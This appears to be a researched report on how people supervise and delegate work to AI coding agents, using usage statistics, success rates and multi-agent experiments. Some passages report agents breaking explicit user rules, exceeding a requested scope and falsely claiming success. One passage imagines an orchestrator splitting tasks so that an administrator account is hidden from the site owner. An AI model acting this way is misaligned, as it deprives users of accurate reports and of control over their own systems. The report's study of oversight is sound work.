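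Auto mode does slightly change how work gets divided. Anthropic says the mode encourages Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. When Claude asks fewer questions, the user gives fewer instructions, so the subgoals are larger. In auto mode, Claude may be more likely to decide for itself whether patients can cancel online, and the reviewing model would have no reason to block either choice because neither is dangerous.

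Long tasks can also weaken limits that the user sets in conversation. If the owner says "don't email patients", the reviewing model treats this as a reason to block such emails. But when a session grows very long, Claude Code condenses the earlier part, and the instruction may be lost. A written rule stays in effect, so the owner could write one that forbids the command that sends email, or requires approval for it even in auto mode, and let the agent do the rest of the 40 hours of work without interruption.

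## Usage records of how people supervise coding agents

Usage records show what people actually leave to an agent within the limits set by its permission modes. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of such records, covering millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models, they could see individual tool calls but couldn't link them into sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

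### How long agents work before they stop

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that newcomers caused part of this decline, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. People may also have returned to narrower tasks at work after hobby projects over the holidays.

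Two other groups have measured turns in Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is based on records from customers of Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is based on almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had with various agents and agreed to make public.

| Source | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
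|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 45 seconds | 42 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

All three found that most turns are very short and a few are very long. Jellyfish's figures are higher partly because it counts a turn that starts and ends within the same minute as one minute long, so its median of one minute is the lowest it could have recorded. Its long turns also include time spent waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and deployment to finish, and another did little except check on something every ten minutes.

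### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them with full auto-approve, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. In the first week, the clinic's owner might review every edit to the booking form before it is made and not need to interrupt, because refusing an edit also stops the agent. After a few months, the owner might let the agent work and stop it only when it starts redesigning the calendar. Anthropic concludes that good supervision means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments against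 requiring approval of every action. But watching works only if the harm develops slowly enough for someone to notice, and an agent can email 2,000 patients before the owner can stop it.

The figures are also weaker evidence of close supervision than they seem. They cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the default settings then encouraged new users to approve each action.

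Interruptions are infrequent even at 9% of turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions were spread evenly, about 31% of four-turn sessions would contain one, compared with 19% at the newcomers' rate. In the remaining sessions, the user may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching.

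Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. On the public API, Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be because complex tasks have too many steps to approve one by one, and because they may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes misclassified tool calls as having human involvement. They are also shares of tool calls, not tasks, so an agent that makes a thousand calls to build a website counts as much as a thousand agents that make one call each.

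Jellyfish Research reports a similar pattern, with low supervision more common in the longest turns. It calls supervision low when the person is active for at most 30% of a turn. That was true of 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length and 83% of those in the top 0.1%. Much of this difference may be arithmetic, since two minutes of typing takes up half of a four-minute turn but only 2% of a 94-minute one. Jellyfish also can't tell whether someone who typed was interrupting the agent or giving it more information.

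Most corrections come after the agent has stopped, so interruption rates don't count them. Baumann and colleagues found that users of Claude Code interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, but objected to the result after roughly 46% of prompts. The 46% figure is approximate because a language model identified the objections, and it agreed with human labels on 79% of test prompts. Interruptions often came just as the agent finished a plan. Leaving planning mode was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it made up 0.1% of all actions. Stopping the agent then is more like refusing to approve its plan than halting work in progress.

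Auto-approval records are harder to interpret from August 2026 onward, because Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans that month. A session without manual approvals may now mean only that the user didn't change the default.

### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to consult the user. Anthropic used Claude to group the reasons for 500,000 of Claude's own stops and 500,000 human interruptions. The table lists the most common reasons.

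| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To get test results or find the cause of a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
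| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Almost half of Claude's stops were to offer a choice or clarify a request. These stops make subgoals smaller because the user's answers count as new instructions, unlike supplying a password or approving an action.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

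Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. An independent study by Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted more often, and that Claude asked questions in only about 3% of turns. In their example, Claude asks a question through a special tool, so the study may have missed questions in Claude's ordinary replies. The users were also early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from that tool's developers. Because the findings conflict, it is unclear how much users can rely on the agent to stop when it should.

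### Testing the deployment overhang

Anthropic infers from three findings in its data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, whereas they should have jumped with new releases if better models were the only reason turns got longer. Anthropic's own staff intervened less often while Claude succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. And even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes, far less than the nearly five-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5.

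The comparison with METR is the weakest of these, as Anthropic partly concedes, because a turn's running time doesn't measure the size of the task. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn would contain about five hours of human work. METR's 50% success threshold also overstates the gap for anyone who wants reliable results. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

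Better models could still be the cause of smooth growth. People may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would spread the effect of each release over time. Jellyfish Research did see a jump with Claude Opus 4.7, whose longest turns rose above 150 minutes soon after its release before settling near 90. The longest turns with Opus 4.6 had held steady at 70 to 100 minutes.

Records of task size show a different trend from records of running time. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the work that people requested from OpenAI's Codex. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Baumann and colleagues found that the median running time of a turn in Claude Code stayed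 fairly stable from January to September. The products and their users differ, but the records suggest that people can delegate much larger tasks without much change in the length of a typical turn.

The order of requests helps explain this. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. The clinic's owner might first ask for the whole reminder feature, then for different wording, an earlier sending time and a larger font. The median of those four turns would reflect the small changes, even though the first request involved a day of work.

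People can also use more autonomy by running several agents at once, which measures of single turns don't capture. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point. Among individual customers, 63.9% never had more than one. The median OpenAI employee ran 2.5 hours of agent work in a day, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours.

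This difference is better evidence for an overhang than turn length is. If the models' abilities were the only limit on delegation, people inside and outside OpenAI should use the same product in similar ways. But OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, share advice with one another and do work that may suit agents unusually well. Some customers may have few large tasks to delegate, or no easy way to check the results.

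Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest here, since they earn more when people use agents more. Both also use models to classify the data. Their records of elapsed time and concurrent agents depend less on a model's judgment than their estimates of task size and complexity do. Neither the records nor the estimates can show that the work people kept for themselves would have gone well if delegated.

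### Whether people hold back for good reason

People may give agents less autonomy than benchmarks suggest because they know where agents fail. If so, part of the apparent overhang would be sensible caution.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, provide some support for this reading. They examined 20,574 real sessions, including an early part of the data that Baumann and colleagues used, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent broke an explicit rule in 38% of these episodes. One developer asked for a minimal change to a single database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27% of episodes and misreported its own work in 23%, for example by saying it had succeeded when it hadn't. An episode could belong to more than one group.

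About 90% of the episodes took extra effort and reduced trust but caused no irreversible damage. Only 9% had a resolution visible in the logs, and in 91% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. The 91% figure probably overstates how much agents depend on people, because Tang and colleagues looked only for problems that developers had complained about, which would rarely include errors that agents found and fixed themselves.

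Developers' own accounts also fit the idea of informed caution. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. The most common reason for intervening, reported by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Among developers who intervened over misunderstandings, 66% wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of other developers.

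People also keep more control over decisions that agents seem to make less well. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. This division makes sense given METR's finding that agents do much worse on tasks that require judgment than on tasks whose answers a program can check.

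Other results suggest that people often don't match their caution to the risk. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy people gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. If people were mainly responding to what agents do badly, the activity should matter more. However, much of the remaining variation could come from individual developers treating activities differently.

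Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice weren't more careful about approvals either. Of these developers, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't add more safeguards to compensate.

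Anthropic found that each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice, even though experts should be the quickest to see where an agent goes wrong. Much of this difference came from the kinds of work the two groups did. In a comparison that controlled for the type and value of the work, among other things, each of the four steps from novice to expert added about 9% to the number of actions per prompt, or roughly 41% in total. Experts may be able to delegate more because they give clearer instructions and can judge the result.

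A direct test would give agents whole tasks that people had split up or done themselves, then compare the quality of the results and the human time spent. Until someone does this on a large scale, we can tell from usage records that people could delegate more, but not how much of that extra delegation would be worthwhile. Changes other than better models may also affect what people delegate. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, more than half the responses called for agents with firmer limits, more visible actions or changes that people could undo. The clinic's owner might hand over the whole booking system sooner if a single command could restore yesterday's version.

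## Task size and success inside AI companies

Usage records show what people delegate, but rarely whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI has published two accounts of its own researchers' work that include success rates, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026). In October, agents completed without human intervention a little under half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is much lower than benchmark results would suggest.

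### How OpenAI counted a success

OpenAI used records of what members of its research organization asked coding agents to do. It calls all these people researchers, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. For the September account, an AI agent that OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier" judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its success chart that covered fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

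Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate a lot. If a fifth of the tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the success rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because research tasks without a clear outcome are probably often the ones that need judgment, and agents do worse at those.

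In the September account, a task counts as successful even if the researcher stepped in along the way. OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The November figures, by contrast, are unassisted success rates, so a task that needed even one correction doesn't count as a success.

A low rate of unassisted success therefore doesn't mean that most of the work failed. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and they probably finished many of the others after someone corrected them. If at least half of all successes still involved an intervention, the total success rate, with or without help, was at least 70%. The share of successes that needed help may have fallen since the summer, in which case the total could be lower.

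### Success by length and type of work

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) both give the November figures for two task lengths.

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March | Unassisted success, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

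Success falls with length, but more slowly than it would with a constant hazard rate, which would turn 46% into 21%.

The type of work seems to matter more than task length. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The 54-point gap compares with 11 points between the two task lengths. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, describes agents as good at watching tests and unreliable at writing core code. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter on average, which would explain part of the difference. But monitoring a training run mostly requires noticing when something goes wrong, while serving code has to be correct,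 fast and compatible with the systems around it.

The two task lengths allow a rough estimate of the time horizon. If the groups represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the kind of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling time of about five months, somewhat longer than the 3.6 months in METR's latest benchmark results.

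On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. This estimate is much less reliable than the 50% horizon because it extends the curve to tasks a tenth as long as those in the data. If the October success rate for longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, the horizon would be 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in either case.

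### How closely researchers supervise

OpenAI's researchers still do most of the planning. For the September account, OpenAI sorted its agents' output by research activity, using an Epoch AI list that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Output in every category had grown since January, including technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was a very small share of the total. People set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

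Researchers interviewed for the November account criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

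Despite these complaints, they value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Agents can evidently be very useful even if they fail at more than half of their longer tasks, perhaps because researchers often notice failures quickly and can help or try again.

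But researchers have little time to supervise each agent. In mid-August, agents in the research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October, the average was 5.7 per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. A researcher who spent all eight hours supervising could therefore spend about 10 minutes on each hour of agent running time in October, down from about 19 in August. Agents spend some of that running time waiting, so they may not need constant attention, but researchers can't be following most of the work step by step.

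Computing is also expensive. The Rundown AI puts the median researcher's computing use in October at $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from the $600 or more that OpenAI reported for mid-August. At $150 an hour, a person's eight-hour day costs $1,200, half as much. OpenAI's researchers probably earn much more than that, and the company doesn't pay its own list prices, but computing is no longer a negligible cost of delegation.

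Some errors appear only after a task seems finished. On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. A classifier that judged such work before its errors were found would have counted some of it as successful.

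### Google's measurements and Naam's comparison

Google's October safety report on its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more cautious about how much agents contribute to research, concluding that AI isn't significantly speeding up AI research and development as a whole. Some parts of the process are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to test forecasts of rapid progress. In his November comparison, horizons at 80% success based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He had already expressed skepticism about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

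Naam starts with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. He converts the score into the horizon METR would be expected to measure for such a model, then divides this by the horizon estimated from the company's own data. The ratios of 33 and 41 are "model-matched", meaning the benchmark estimate is for models comparable to those behind the internal data.

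Naam also compares the internal figures with the most capable models available on September 1. Those models had an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes from the rough curve above. If the model-matched ratios use the same internal figures, the benchmark estimates behind them are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models and 6.2 hours for Google's.

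The choice of models therefore changes the ratio about fourfold. The larger ratios also depend on a benchmark horizon above 16 hours, a range in which METR considered its earlier measurements unreliable. The model-matched ratios better show how benchmarks differ from real work.

Naam says the gap exists partly because evaluators need tasks that a program can score, which tends to leave out messier work. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new open-ended tasks and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them.

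### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that the ECI may not be the right measure. It summarizes many abilities, so a model could score well on it without being equally good at long software tasks, and converting scores to hours adds more uncertainty. But METR's direct measurements also show a gap. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes on METR's tasks, nearly six times the 12 minutes inside OpenAI several months later. Even if the conversion made benchmark horizons three times too long, the model-matched ratio for OpenAI would still be 11.

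A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, Naam's conclusions about the whole industry could be too pessimistic. But Anthropic's lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI and Google with benchmark estimates for their own level of capability.

The public evidence about Anthropic is also hard to compare with OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The Rundown AI reports the estimate as 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is again a benchmark result, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in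 February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task can count even if Claude needed help.

Forecasters disagree about what this acceleration means. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate as a sign that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their estimate and Naam's could both be correct about the present, because agents can speed up research a great deal even if they need frequent help and can't complete large tasks alone.

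The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong, or to fix a problem that needs access the agent doesn't have. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Correcting the October figures for this would raise the rough 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 34, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.5. This correction is large, but much smaller than the gap. Agents would be completing 80% of the possible four-to-eight-hour tasks only if 56% of all tasks of that length were impossible.

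Some of the gap may also arise because METR bases task lengths on how long a newcomer to the project would take. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time its own researchers would need, OpenAI would assign the same task a shorter length. If newcomers took three times as long as those researchers, the 12-minute horizon would become 36 minutes on METR's scale, and the ratio would fall from 33 to 11. Together with a realistic share of impossible tasks, this could explain a good part of the difference, but it wouldn't make agents any more useful to a researcher who already knows the project.

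Changes in what people delegate also make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI found that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length accounts for the increase in length, but not for harder tasks of the same length. Suppose agents complete 70% of easy three-hour tasks and 20% of hard ones, and four in five delegated tasks are easy. The overall success rate is 60%. If agents improve to 80% on easy tasks and 35% on hard ones, and researchers respond by delegating equal numbers of each, the overall rate falls to 57.5% even though the agents have improved at both.

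The Rundown AI notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. The rise from 23% to 46% could therefore understate or overstate the agents' progress. It also gives little information about the tasks that researchers kept for themselves, in many cases presumably because they expected an agent to fail.

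### Subgoal sizes for research work

Researchers would save very little time by delegating work in 12-minute pieces, even with an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. In the cost model, with six minutes to write each instruction and six minutes of review per hour of work, pieces that small would take 45 minutes of human time per hour of work.

Replacing the cost model's success curve with the one estimated from OpenAI's October data makes the best subgoal size about two hours. Only about half the attempts would succeed, but the researcher would spend about 17 minutes per hour of work. Any size between one and four and a half hours would increase that time by at most 10%. These figures still depend on the cost model's assumptions about review and retries. If retrying never helps and the researcher has to do the failed pieces by hand, the best size falls to about 40 minutes, and the researcher's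 time rises to 34 minutes per hour of work.

For typical research tasks at OpenAI, the data therefore support subgoals of roughly 40 minutes to a few hours. Larger subgoals may be worthwhile when the researcher is available to help, as in most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September account.

Success rates vary widely around the average, depending on the type of work. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task, and each attempt takes 24 minutes to specify and review. At the 79% success rate for monitoring, the expected human time is about half an hour. At the 25% rate for inference code, it is 1 hour and 36 minutes if every new attempt has the same chance of success. If retrying wouldn't help and the researcher has to write the code after one failed attempt, the expected time is 2 hours and 39 minutes, only slightly less than the three hours it would take without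 an agent. Inference code should therefore go to agents in smaller pieces, or only where good tests exist.

There is less evidence about projects of several days. OpenAI reported in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% unassisted success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because well-defined tasks are easier than average and the people directing the system can correct its mistakes.

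Leaving the direction to the agent can go badly. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a weekend experiment in which the programmer Ronacher asked GPT-6 Astra to develop a version of the Python programming language with virtual threads, a way to run many tasks at once, and different rules for where variables apply. He let it choose its own way of working, keep its own notes and start subagents. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), it had produced a lot of code but, in his judgment, nothing of value. Ronacher considers the model extremely impressive, and one experiment can't show how often such projects fail. Looking at the design after the first few hours might have shown him whether to continue.

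## Agents that set subgoals for other agents

In Ronacher's experiment, GPT-6 Astra could start subagents, so it both divided the work and did it. An orchestrator like this usually works in a loop. It studies the goal and the state of the project, splits the goal into pieces, writes an instruction for each piece and assigns the pieces to subagents. When the results come back, it accepts them, has the work redone or changes the rest of the plan.

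### One goal and forty subgoals

Suppose the clinic's owner wants agents to build half of the website in a day, and that half would take a skilled person 20 hours. The owner could write forty instructions, one for each half-hour function, or set one goal and let an orchestrator write the forty instructions. The table uses the cost model's figures of six minutes per instruction and six minutes of review per hour of work, and does not account for failures.

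| | Owner sets forty subgoals | Owner sets one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal size | Half an hour | 20 hours |
| Length of each worker's task | Half an hour | Half an hour |
| Length of the plan the AI system makes | Half an hour | 20 hours |
| Owner's time | 6 hours | 2.1 hours |

The workers may get identical tasks in both cases, but the owner now makes one decision instead of forty. The orchestrator decides which functions the website needs, what each one should do and in what order to build them. The owner probably saves less time than the table shows, because describing a whole day's goal well takes more than six minutes.

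A plan can be unreliable even if each of its tasks is short. On METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 completes 87% of half-hour tasks and about 43% of 20-hour tasks. If forty workers each had an 87% chance of writing their function correctly and nobody checked their work, all forty functions would be right 0.4% of the time. If the orchestrator caught nine failures in ten and had those functions redone until it accepted them, the figure would rise to 55%. These numbers assume that each attempt is independent and that each function is as hard as a separate half-hour task. The plan's success depends mainly on how well the orchestrator checks the work, but the orchestrator must also have chosen the right forty functions.

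The safety argument for small subgoals requires people to set the subgoals and judge each step, so giving workers short tasks isn't enough when another agent sets those tasks. A worker with half an hour has little room to plan, but the orchestrator plans for the whole day. It could have one worker create an administrator account "for testing" and another leave test accounts off the owner's user list. Each request would look reasonable, but together they would hide an administrator account from the owner. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, that people could hide harmful projects from agents by splitting them up in this way, because the harm may appear only when someone combines the pieces.

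### Experiments that compare teams with single agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* describes a research tool from June 2025 in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search in parallel. According to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, the lead agent starts three to five subagents, and the system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. It used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work. Anthropic considered the design a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, which at the time included most coding.

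In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects by giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table compares single agents with teams led by an orchestrator.

| Type of task | Single agent | Team with orchestrator | Relative change |
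|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

The financial questions divided naturally into separate tasks. One agent could read news about regulation, another search company filings and a third assess the effect on operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The orchestrator instead had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

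Coordination took many more turns and tokens even when it didn't reduce success. Teams with an orchestrator averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and had about a third as many successes per token. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten.

An orchestrator did limit the spread of errors. Kim and colleagues used records of the runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent set at 1, the estimate was 17.2 for teams whose members worked separately and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator that checked results before combining them. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, with teams failing only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

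They also estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold would matter for current models, which exceed it on many kinds of work. But the statistical effect behind it was only suggestive after the researchers corrected for testing many effects at once. The command-line tasks also don't fit it well, because the orchestrator made results worse even though single agents succeeded only 34% of the time. The tasks were tiny by current standards, with an average budget of 4,800 tokens. A project that takes days may need a team because one agent can't keep track of all the details.

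In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) says the main reason to separate planning from execution is that a single agent on a large project has to remember the overall goal while it works on the details. Lin, who works on long-running agents at the code editor company Cursor, thinks this is why such agents drift. In Cursor's system, planners never write code and workers never plan.

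In July 2026, Cursor tested an older and a newer version of this system on the same task, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its documentation. Both versions used the same models and had the same amount of time. With the model Grok 4.5, the new version passed 80% of a hidden set of tests within four hours, while the old one got so far off course that Cursor had to pause it before the second hour. So the same model can succeed or fail depending on how its agents coordinate, though this experiment doesn't show how a single agent would have done.

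Quality hardly changed when a strong model did the planning and a cheaper one did the work, but cost varied greatly. Kim and colleagues had earlier found that strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. One explanation for the difference is that by 2026, even cheap models could handle small, well-described pieces of code.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens, and the total kept rising. These results measure token use, so they don't show which team size produces the best application.

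### Long builds and what people supplied

Three large projects show what teams of agents can do over days or weeks. None had a control group, and people gave each team substantial help before it started.

| Project | Agents | Running time | Who divided the work | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's web browser | Hundreds at once | About a week | Planner agents | Roles, detailed instructions, time limits |
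| C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Each agent chose its own tasks | Tests, a reference compiler, automatic restarts |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | One lead agent | 60 statements, 47 proved lemmas, a proof checker |

Cursor first let agents of equal rank choose tasks from a shared file. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. When Cursor removed the locks, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then introduced planners, workers and a judge that decided after each cycle whether to continue. Fortune (2026) compared this structure to a software team. The agents wrote over a million lines of code for a browser, but Lin wrote that they still needed periodic fresh starts to keep from drifting.

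In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes Cursor's final design, which no longer included a judge. A main planner can give parts of its job to subplanners, which can divide them again. Workers know nothing about the larger system. When they finish, they report to their planner, noting any concerns and any departures from the instructions. Nobody at Cursor had to intervene once a run began.

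However, people rewrote the instructions between runs. The agents had spent time on obscure browser features because the instructions didn't set priorities, and had used outside software that they were supposed to replace. The first version's basic design couldn't be extended into a complete browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. Workers could not have prevented these planning errors by doing their own tasks perfectly.

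Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be completely correct. Under that rule, one small mistake could stall the whole system as many agents tried to fix it at once. Lin found that the error rate stayed low and steady without the rule, and suggested a final cleanup before release. Dropping the rule saves time but makes it less useful for a person to inspect individual changes during the run, since some of the errors would soon disappear anyway.

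In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working without an orchestrator. Each copy picked the next obvious problem, claimed it in a shared folder, and started a fresh session when it finished. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in computing costs, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

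Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent most of his effort on tests and on the agents' environment. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini found a way to divide this task. He compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler, so each agent could look for bugs in a different set of files.

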